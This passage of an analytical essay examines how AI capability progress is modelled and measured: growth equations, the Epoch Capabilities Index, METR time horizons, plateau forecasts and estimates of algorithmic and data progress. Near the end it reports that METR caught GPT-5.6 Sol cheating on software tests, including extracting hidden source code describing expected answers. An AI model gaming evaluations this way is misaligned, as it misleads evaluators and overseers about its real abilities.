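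Because the equation describes a whole field's knowledge with one number, it doesn't record which ideas the field has found. It therefore cannot represent a discovery that is useless until someone makes another. Jones himself points out in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) that new ideas are often combinations of existing ones and that leading growth models largely leave this out.

### Two preprints with explicit learning terms

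In Jones's equation, learning is part of the general effect of A on new progress. Two recent preprints, neither peer-reviewed, give learning its own term. Both are about total economic output, so their equations do not directly describe the capability of individual AI models.

Kurniady (2025), in *Total Output of the Future*, multiplies economic output by a term for AI systems that keep learning after their developers release them:

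(S · D)^q, where q = q₀ + ρ · log(S · D)

Here S is the stock of deployed self-learning systems, and D is the volume and quality of the data available to them. Because the two are multiplied, a shortage of either limits the whole term. The coefficient ρ sets how quickly the exponent rises as S and D grow. Kurniady's examples of self-learning systems include AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself. Kurniady excludes ChatGPT and Claude because they do not update their knowledge after release. The term therefore mostly describes a future economy, and Kurniady says no data yet exist to test it.

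If S · D grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so the exponent q rises too and output grows at an increasing rate. Kurniady also offers a proof that output cannot become infinite at any finite date, but the proof assumes that the growth rates of S and D are bounded. In the model, S depends on AI-specific capital such as chips and data centres. If higher output pays for more of that capital, as in the economic loops that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the growth rate of S may keep rising. The absence of an explosion is therefore largely an assumption of the model, and the logarithm does not guarantee it.

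*Automation Thresholds* stays closer to Jones. In its equation, A is the economy's general stock of ideas, L is the number of human researchers and M is the stock of AI capital:

dA/dt = δ · (L + ηM)^λ · A^φ, where η = η₀ · Z^θ

The new element is η, the research productivity of each unit of AI capital. It rises with Z, the economy's accumulated compute, and the exponent θ sets how strongly. (The preprint calls this exponent β, a letter already in use here.) Past compute therefore has a lasting effect on research, separate from the effect of past ideas. Doubling accumulated compute makes AI capital 4.5% more productive in research if θ is 0.064, and 11.7% more productive if θ is 0.159.

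Even a weak learning effect can make explosive growth possible in this model. Growth becomes explosive if AI's share of research effort exceeds (1−φ)/(λ(1+θ)). The proofs appendix gives a numerical example in which λ and φ are both 0.5. Without a learning effect (θ = 0), the threshold is 100%, which AI's share cannot exceed. With θ at 0.08, the threshold falls to about 93%.

The estimates of θ don't measure this effect, however. They come from regressions of benchmark scores on each model's training compute. The lower estimate uses 131 models, and the higher one uses 56 recent frontier models. These regressions show that models trained with more compute tend to score better, but they don't measure research productivity, and they use the compute of a single training run where the theory calls for an accumulated total. Compute explains only about 5% of the variation in scores in the 131-model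 sample.

There are other reasons for caution. The calibration appendix gives the baseline as 0.064 in one place and 0.08 in another. It also reports that a higher θ slightly reduces growth in 2050, but only because accumulated compute is 0.32 that year in the chosen units, and raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. In the proofs, the equation for explosive growth divides by 1−φ, while the appendix's earlier derivation does not. The extra division doesn't change the threshold, but it doubles the pace of acceleration when φ is 0.5. A proof about wages still contains the line "Wait, this suggests the premium falls, which contradicts Part 3!" The equation usefully illustrates how learning from accumulated compute could enter a growth model, but its numerical forecasts deserve little weight.

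### Why the position of the logarithm matters

Kurniady uses a logarithm to represent diminishing returns to scale, yet the model's growth accelerates. A numerical example shows how, using an accumulated input X that grows tenfold each year. It compares the logarithm of X with two power laws, one with a fixed exponent and one whose exponent contains a logarithm.

| Accumulated input X | log₁₀ X | X^0.5 | X^(0.5 + 0.1 · log₁₀ X) |
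|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 32 | 251 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 100 | 3,981 |

The logarithm of the total rises by 1 each year, so its percentage growth falls from 100% to 50% and then 33%. The fixed power law, the form of the learning term in *Automation Thresholds*, grows by a factor of 3.2 every year. The last column grows by a factor of 6.3, then 10, then 16.

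The exponent in that last column has diminishing returns, as Kurniady intended, since each further 0.1 takes ten times as much input. But the exponent applies to the entire stock, so an extra 0.1 multiplies the result by only 1.26 when X is 10, and by 2.5 when X is 10,000. The logarithm of X^q is q · log X. If q itself contains log X, the product contains (log X)², which rises faster and faster as log X rises steadily.

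Jones's solution has no squared term, and a plot of log A against the logarithm of cumulative research approaches a straight line with slope 1/β. A Kurniady-style exponent would make the curve bend upwards indefinitely, and Kurniady proposes to test for it by including a squared logarithm in regressions. That test could easily mislead in a short record, because Jones's curve also bends upwards at first if the count of research starts late and uncounted earlier work dominates the total. This early bend could show up as a squared term in a regression even if the curve would soon straighten.

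## Does capability rise with the logarithm of accumulated inputs?

Combining Jones's model with the formula from Ho and colleagues makes capability the sum of two logarithms, one of training compute and one of accumulated research. Checking this requires a capability scale that covers many years of progress, and no single benchmark does. GPT-2 was much better than its predecessor, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Recent reasoning models would probably all get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019.

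### A common scale

Ho and colleagues built a longer scale by joining 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, but the overlaps connect them. If one model has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another has scores on benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 help to place all three benchmarks on one scale. The fitting procedure starts with every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty at zero, then adjusts them all together until the S-shaped formula for expected scores best matches the real scores.

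The benchmark scores don't fix the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling them all and halving every benchmark's slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. When the researchers refitted the scale 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks, 95% of the yearly rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so the pace does not depend on a handful of tests.

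The ECI is a stretched version of this scale. GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 0.84 units on the original scale and 20 points on the ECI, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points.

### How much does ten times the compute add?

In the formula C = k · log(F) + b, the constant k is the capability gained per e-fold of training compute, meaning each time compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe. Three families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The estimates were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. Their average, 0.168, is equivalent to about 4 index points per e-fold, or 9 per tenfold increase in compute, which is about 2.3 e-folds.

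Current index scores suggest a steeper slope for one of these families. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 2-7B scores 98.4 and Llama 2-70B scores 113.6. The larger model has ten times as many parameters, so it needed about ten times the compute if both trained on the same amount of text. The 15.2-point gap implies a slope of about 6.6 points per e-fold, which can be rounded to 6.5, or 15 points per tenfold increase. Both scores have wide margins of error, and 15 is best treated as a high estimate.

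The formula counts better algorithms the same way as more training compute, so the slope also applies to effective compute. The best ECI score has recently risen by 14 points a year, and the table shows how fast effective compute would have had to grow to produce that rise.

| Basis for the slope | Points per e-fold | Points per tenfold increase | Yearly growth in effective compute needed for 14 points |
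|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama 2 models, current index | 6.5 | 15 | 9-fold |
| One line through all models (k = 0.22) | 5.2 | 12 | 15-fold |
| Average of three Llama families (k = 0.168) | 4.0 | 9 | 33-fold |

The steepest slope is consistent with the estimates given earlier. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.5-fold, effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which would add 15 points. With the shallowest slope, the same gain would require another factor of three in effective compute, from a source such as faster algorithmic progress.

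But the steep slope doesn't fit the models that had no reasoning training. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, annual growth of 4.1-fold should have added 9 points a year even without better algorithms, yet the best of these models improved by only 6. Perhaps compute grew more slowly for these leading models than for notable models in general, or perhaps each tenfold increase adds less at the top of the range. The Llama 3.1 family offers weak evidence for the second explanation. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, a ninefold increase, added 10 points, while going from 70 billion to 405 billion, a sixfold increase, added only 3.5. There are too few models, and the margins of error are too wide, to tell whether the line is straight.

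### The same progress in hours

The time horizon rose over the same period, but its path looks very different. Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives METR's estimates for the models below.

| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
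| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 12 hours |

GPT-5's horizon is longer here than the 2 hours 17 minutes given earlier because METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks. From the first model to the last, the index rises by 29 points, or less than 25%, while the horizon becomes 180 times as long.

Ho and colleagues found a simple link between the two measures. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with capability, which accounted for 85% of its variation between models. On their original scale, with the horizon H in minutes,

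H = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

If C rises by the same amount g every year, the horizon H is multiplied by exp(3.69g) every year. At their rate of 0.55 units a year, H grows 7.6-fold a year and doubles about every four months. Linear growth in C and exponential growth in H can therefore describe the same models.

The returns to compute also look different when capability is measured as a horizon in hours. On the steep slope, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points. At the launch rate of 5 points per doubling of the horizon, those 15 points make the horizon eight times as long, so it rises almost in proportion to compute.

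The conversion rate may not be stable. Each doubling of the horizon came with about 5 index points between GPT-4 and o1, compared with only 2.5 between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so much of that difference could be noise.

### Is there a correct axis?

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equality comes from the formula that turns capability into expected scores, and there are other ways to write the same formula. Let S = exp(C) and T = exp(D), where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The expected score becomes

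S^α / (S^α + T^α)

This predicts exactly the same score for each model on each benchmark. If C has risen linearly, S has risen exponentially, and no benchmark result could show which is the true measure of capability.

Ho and colleagues chose the S-shaped curve, but they also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which predicted held-out scores about as well. The straight line would space the models somewhat differently.

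METR derives the time horizon from a similar formula. It treats the chance of success as an S-shaped function of the logarithm of the model's horizon minus the logarithm of the task's length. The logarithm of the horizon corresponds to C, and the horizon corresponds to S.

Hours have an advantage over index points, because they have a natural zero and employers already pay for labour by the hour. But the time horizon gives strange results as a measure of ability. Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Measured in hours, capability rose as much in those two months as in the entire previous history of AI. This may be a reasonable description of how long a job one can hand over, but it is much less convincing as a description of skill. A novice may need a week for a repair that takes an experienced programmer an hour,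 but few people would call the programmer forty times as skilled.

So neither axis is more correct than the other, and claims that progress is linear or exponential, or that compute has diminishing returns, depend on which one is used. Other conclusions hold on any axis that keeps the models in the same order. The date when models first reached a given level stays the same, and so does the compute they needed to reach it. A compute-equivalent gain also stays the same, because it compares two methods at equal capability. A halt in progress looks flat on every such axis.

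Changing the scale of an axis can remove a gradual acceleration but not a sudden one. Any smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a break by the same factor, so a doubling of speed remains a doubling. However, the break may come from the test rather than the models. METR's original tasks combined 66 very short software tasks with much longer ones. If small differences in ability matter more on the longer tasks, steady progress will seem to speed up when models reach them. The ECI could have a similar problem if many benchmarks that suit reasoning models appeared at the same time as those models.

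### Straight lines against accelerating curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that bend upwards, one of which reaches infinity at a finite date.

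A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better even if it is useless for forecasting. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early data only, measured its errors on later models, and repeated this with one more observation added to the early data each time. It compared the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also checked whether removing single observations or short stretches of data changed which curve performed best.

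On three of the four measures, the two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, forecast best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the study supports an acceleration but doesn't establish its shape. The two-line fit also requires knowing which models count as reasoning models, and a forecaster in August 2024 would have had none from which to estimate the second line.

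WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on in training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check.

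Ho and colleagues had already looked for a break in their own scale and found one in April 2024, when yearly progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. That was five months before the first reasoning models, which is evidence against the idea that those models caused the whole acceleration. But the method isn't very reliable. On artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

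### Curves that level off

Epoch AI's smooth curves were all straight or bent upwards, so the study did not test for a gradual slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a slowdown fits METR's data at least as well as continued exponential growth. They took the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, a curve that starts almost exponentially, becomes nearly straight and then levels off. Its inflection point, where the horizon's growth in hours starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

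Their second model treats capability as a product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Here h is the time horizon, and the base and reasoning terms are each sigmoids in time. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted model puts the inflection point for base capability in November 2024 and projects the one for reasoning in June 2026. On this account, reasoning arrived just as the gains from larger models and more data were running out, so the combined growth of two technologies that each level off looked like a single trend with no limit.

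Ge and colleagues prove a general result about products of this kind. Suppose that three technologies each grow exponentially at a rate of 1 before levelling off, one after another. Their product grows at a rate of 3 at first, at about 2 after the first technology levels off, and at about 1 after the second, and it stops growing after the third. Progress then continues only if breakthroughs produce new technologies, which no one can predict from the historical curve.

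The simple sigmoid had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They fitted the sigmoid to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the horizon's logarithm. Fitting to the horizon itself gives early models almost no weight. A squared error of 27 corresponds to a typical miss of about 5 minutes, which is negligible for GPT-5 but longer than GPT-4's entire horizon. Ge and colleagues also measured these errors on the data they used for the fit. The later version of the paper has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still presents the work as a challenge to fragile forecasts rather than a rigorous forecast of its own.

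Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, add successive technologies together instead of multiplying them:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave i has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ at which it grows fastest, and a width wᵢ. The researchers fitted this model to the cumulative number of famous AI systems since 1950 and checked it against counts of AI papers. They concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040 without a fundamental innovation.

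These data are a poor guide to capability, because a minor system and a revolutionary one each add 1 to the count. A cumulative count of systems is more like the horizontal axis of an experience curve, which measures accumulated effort, than the vertical axis. The estimated midpoint also lies just beyond the end of the data, in 2023. Data from before the midpoint of a logistic curve give little information about where it will level off, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

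### How did the sigmoid forecast turn out?

A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. On METR's older measurements, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes two months after the estimated inflection, so the simple sigmoid implied a ceiling below about five hours. GPT-5's measured horizon is longer with METR's new tasks, and raising the ceiling in proportion would bring it to six or seven hours.

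METR's central estimates for two later models are hard to reconcile with a ceiling of seven hours, but the measurements are rough. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 four days before the date on the preprint, and METR's central estimate for it was 12 hours, with the lower end of the interval at 5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person that long, so nobody could say how far above 16 hours the model was.

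The product of two sigmoids is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. A strong result from early 2026 therefore does not count against the plateau. METR's next major measurement, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, does little to test this forecast because METR considered none of the resulting figures reliable. METR (2026) detected more cheating by the model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these attempts.

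The ECI offers another check, since a real plateau would look flat on any axis. Epoch AI fitted its straight line to leading reasoning models released up to June 2026. Extended to early September, the line predicts a score of 165, with a 90% range from 162 to 171. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a score of 166 for Astra, which OpenAI released that month. Progress was therefore still on trend in data that came after the fit. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software, where it trailed an Anthropic model. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still described capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly. There is no sign yet of the predicted plateau, but the forecast covers only three months.

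### What a logarithmic fit does not prove

Even a perfect fit between capability and the logarithm of compute would not show that capability depends on accumulated inputs. The F in the formula is the compute of one training run. Suppose a developer trains one model a year and uses 4.1 times as much compute each time. After several years, the total compute of all its runs stays at about 1.3 times that of the latest run. Replacing F with this total would therefore shift the line sideways without changing its slope or the quality of the fit.

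The Llama comparisons are better evidence that compute itself raises capability, because the recipe stays fixed within each family. For the same reason, they can't show whether past research helps. Across all models, the slope rises from 0.168 to 0.22, probably because models with more compute also tend to have better algorithms, whose effect the fit attributes to compute.

The formula can also miss inputs that do not count as training compute. Epoch AI points out that reasoning models arrived together with longer computation when answering and more training by trial and error. If a model scores higher because it spends longer on each question, the formula counts the gain as a better algorithm, since training compute hasn't risen.

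Distillation lets compute accumulate across models in a way that figures for the final training run miss. A developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger one, so the new model benefits from the compute already spent on the larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main analysis because this extra compute could distort the relationship between capability and the final run's compute. Including them hardly changed the average slope, which fell from 0.168 to 0.163, but that test added only one family of models. Developers often don't disclose distillation, and Ho and colleagues think even o3, a leading model in 2025, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Some apparent gains from better algorithms may therefore come from compute spent on earlier models.

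## Why is it hard to separate better algorithms from more compute?

Developers know how much compute they used to train a model, but nobody can measure its algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers infer it from published models by estimating how much of the improvement came from extra compute and attributing the rest to better algorithms. If they underestimate the contribution of compute, they overestimate that of algorithms, and vice versa.

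### The estimate for 2012 to 2023

The usual baseline is still *Algorithmic progress in language models*, with its halving of required compute about every eight months. The researchers gathered results for about 400 language models, of which 231 came with all the details they needed. Each result gave a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, on one of three standard text collections. They started from a scaling law that other researchers had fitted to experiments:

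L = E + P/N^p + Q/D^q

Here L is the loss, N is how many adjustable numbers the model has, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants.

To include algorithmic progress, the researchers replaced each later model's size, N, with N · e^(xt) and the amount of text it trained on, D, with D · e^(yt), where t is the number of years since a reference date. Training takes about 6 · N · D FLOP, so better algorithms alone make effective compute grow at a rate of x + y a year.

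The central estimates are about 0.06 for x and 0.90 for y. Their sum of 0.96 implies that the required compute halves every 8.7 months. The researchers refitted the formula to resampled data and got a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. They also tried around 90 versions of the formula. The ten best versions together gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

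The data constrain the total much more tightly than its parts. Neither x nor y differed significantly from zero on its own, because refits that raised one tended to lower the other. We therefore can't tell from the study whether researchers mostly learned to use text better or to build better networks.

At the estimated pace, better algorithms would have reduced the compute needed for the same performance 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while training compute grew about a million-fold. The researchers are wary of the 22,000-fold figure because no saving in their data reached even 10,000-fold. In a separate calculation, they attributed 60–95% of the performance improvement to compute and 5–40% to algorithms.

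### Two explanations of the same history

Suppose the best model scores 100 in the first year with 10^22 FLOP of training compute, 115 a year later with 10^23, and 130 a year after that with 10^24. Each tenfold increase in compute could add 15 points while algorithms contribute nothing, or better algorithms could add 15 points a year while the extra compute contributes nothing. Both explanations fit all three scores perfectly.

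| | Points per tenfold increase in compute | Points per year from better algorithms | Implied yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Predicted score in the last year with only 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute matters more | 10 | 5 | 3.2-fold | 110 |
| Algorithms matter more | 5 | 10 | 100-fold | 120 |

The implied growth rates differ so much because the value of compute enters the calculation twice. If a given increase in compute adds fewer points, algorithms must explain more of the 15 points, and each of those points is equivalent to a larger multiple of compute.

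This is the same difficulty that Sahal found with experience curves, where production rises with time. A researcher needs models that depart from the trend to choose between the explanations, such as a late model trained with little compute. Such models exist because developers in the same year have very different budgets, and the estimate from 2012 to 2023 depends heavily on those differences.

### Labs choose their own compute

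Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the differences between labs are probably not random. If they were, they could be used to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. The 2024 study assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms on any given date, but some are ahead of others, and labs can see how good their methods are in small experiments before deciding how large a model to train.

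Whitfill simplifies the scaling law by considering only the amount of training text. Let ε stand for how far a lab's algorithms are above or below the average for their date. With the letters used above, the true relationship is

ln L = ln Q − q · ln D − q · y · t − q · ε

Researchers can observe the loss L, the data D and the date t, but not ε, so they leave the last term out. This doesn't bias the estimates if D and ε are unrelated. But if labs with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data, so it overestimates q and underestimates y, the rate of algorithmic progress. If labs with better algorithms use less data, it underestimates q and overestimates y.

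Companies with better methods could plausibly use either more or less data and compute than their rivals. A company with excellent data engineers may have both the largest datasets and the best methods. But a company that can already beat its rivals with a modest training run has less reason to pay for a huge one.

Whitfill's proof also gives the size of the error. After some rearrangement, it says that the estimated rate ŷ satisfies

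ŷ + g = (y + g) · v/(v + c)

where g is the growth rate of training data, v is the variance of ln D around its trend, and c is the covariance between ln D and ε. (The formula requires c to be greater than −v.) Suppose the true rate y is 0.5, g is 0.7 and v is 1. If c is 0.2, the estimate is 0.3. If c is −0.2, the estimate is 0.8. If v is only 0.5, because labs' datasets stay closer to the trend, the same two values of c give 0.16 and 1.3. So the more closely data and dates rise together, the more damage a given covariance does.

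To see how large the error might be, Whitfill took the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and generated artificial losses with a known rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated only 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much hidden quality varies between labs, which Whitfill had to assume.

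Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed suggest that the 2024 study's estimate of the rate of progress is too high. The exponent q is about 0.37 in those experiments, compared with about 0.04 in the study. Since the rate of progress is the time coefficient divided by q, Whitfill calculates, as a first pass, that the study overstates progress about ninefold.

I doubt that selection bias explains all of this gap. In Whitfill's simplified model, the regression gets the average yearly fall in loss right and errs only in how it divides that fall between data and algorithms. If q is really 0.37, data account for much more of the fall, so the time coefficient must be smaller. It would be negative if datasets grew by more than about 11% a year, which they surely did while compute budgets were doubling every six months, and a negative coefficient would mean that algorithms had been getting worse.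 Whitfill acknowledges that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes the difference to the range of model sizes in its data.

The general criticism still applies. Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a February 2026 post for Epoch AI. With updated data, the study's interval now runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

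Whitfill suggests either running experiments in which researchers assign the compute and the algorithms, or looking for an event that changed labs' compute without changing the quality of their algorithms. Such events may be hard to find, since a lab that unexpectedly loses chips also loses some of the experiments that would have improved its algorithms.

### Later estimates

Because newer models also tend to use more compute, Ho and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of compute by measuring how capability rises with log compute within Llama families, where the training recipe is fixed. They then applied that slope to every developer's models. Among the leading models, the capability that compute didn't explain rose by 0.297 units a year. With their average slope of k = 0.168, that is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

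The estimate depends heavily on which model family is used to calculate the slope. Using Llama 2 alone gives a 4-fold yearly gain, while using Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The researchers' main estimate is based on the most capable models, some of which may lead because of a large budget rather than good methods. When the researchers instead followed the models with the best algorithms for their date, the estimate rose to 9-fold.

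A much higher figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index of benchmarks, Aaron Scher identified the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median yearly fall in required compute was 16-fold, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was about 60-fold.

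Individual lines ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and Scher's own overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The table sets these estimates beside Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI post.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in required compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Initial training on text, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (updated) |
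| Ho and colleagues | Mostly initial training, leading models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (author's overall view) |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The last row is Ho's personal judgment rather than a calculation. He started from the published estimates and allowed for later stages of training, such as the training that produces reasoning models, which none of those estimates fully captures. Developers publish too little about the compute they use in those stages for anyone to calculate a trend. He also makes a simpler comparison between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but did far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The difference suggests a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

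The estimates in the table share many of the same weaknesses, so their agreement that progress is fast is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, it is hard to reconcile all of them with very slow progress. I would take "several-fold a year" seriously but put little weight on any particular number.

### Catching up is easier than leading

MIRI's figure is higher partly because it measures a different kind of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the best model possible with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is fairly easy to observe, but measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well a model that nobody built would perform, such as one with today's compute and the methods of five years ago.

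Distillation can make algorithmic progress look larger than it is. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, and took only 3% as much compute to train. Comparing only the final training runs would suggest that the required compute had fallen more than 30-fold. But DistilBERT learned from BERT, so it also depended on the compute used to train BERT. Distillation did not give developers a way to use BERT's full training budget 30 times as efficiently.

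Followers also have the advantage of knowing that the goal is achievable, and they may know roughly how the leader got there. But if extra compute brings rapidly diminishing gains at the frontier, progress there may matter more to the leaders' results than the smaller catch-up figure for a modest model suggests.

Catch-up figures also depend on how efficient the first model was. One critic of the MIRI analysis objected that the result depended heavily on two large models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker algorithms, which would have made the models easy to match with less compute. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the specific claim was wrong but still considered the method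 unreliable, because its results varied so much with choices that shouldn't matter.

Comparing a single pair of models can give a badly misleading estimate of algorithmic progress, as an example from Epoch AI shows. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving happened every month, the required compute would fall 244-million-fold in a year, and nobody believes that algorithms improved that fast. The gap arose because one company used compute more sparingly than the other.

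Forecasting when smaller developers will be able to match today's best model requires the catch-up rate. In the growth models described earlier, A stands for something closer to frontier progress, so using a catch-up rate of 60-fold for A would greatly overstate how productive research is.

### How much of the progress is better data?

If algorithms became 10 times as efficient each year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two networks don't look that different.

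Better data could explain much of the difference. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters call all progress that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic", and that most of this progress comes from better training data. Developers once trained models on web text with little filtering. They now filter it heavily, pay experts to write more and use existing models to generate examples of the tasks they care about. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, which would be strange if data made little difference.

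In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author named Han compared the effects of newer data and newer training recipes. They took one public recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of only 3.7.

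If the savings from changing the data and the recipe were independent, changing both would cut the compute needed about 44-fold. The actual reduction was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But judging by the compute figures, the two effects seem to overlap considerably, so there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

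The experiment avoids the selection problem because the researchers chose the compute themselves. Its main weakness is its size, since a training run of 10^19 FLOP is tiny by current standards. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so choosing text carefully may help them more than it would help large ones. This suggests that the experiment overstates the importance of recipes at the frontier. However, many improvements to recipes were meant to keep enormous training runs from failing, and they don't benefit a small run that would have succeeded anyway, which suggests an understatement.

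The choice of test also matters. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the 2019 collection, probably because the benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They might have done better on a programming benchmark. Better data may also explain less of the original eight-month estimate than of the later ones, because the original study measured how well models predicted fixed collections of text. Training data that prepares a model for exam questions doesn't necessarily make it much better at predicting a Wikipedia article.

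Patel also made an indirect argument for data in an earlier essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He noted that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy data by collecting a public model's answers, he argued, but they can't copy its developer's private training tricks in the same way, so data must be the main driver. This argument is suggestive at best, because methods also spread through publications and people who change jobs.

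The distinction matters for whether past progress helps or hinders later progress. Most of the collections in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages. Researchers can choose the best pages only once, so further selection should bring smaller gains, as happens when the easy ideas are found first. Text written by models might get around this limit, but the experiment didn't test that. AI systems may also be able to speed up the search for better data, since they could try many selections and keep the ones that work.

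### Cheaper to train and cheaper to run

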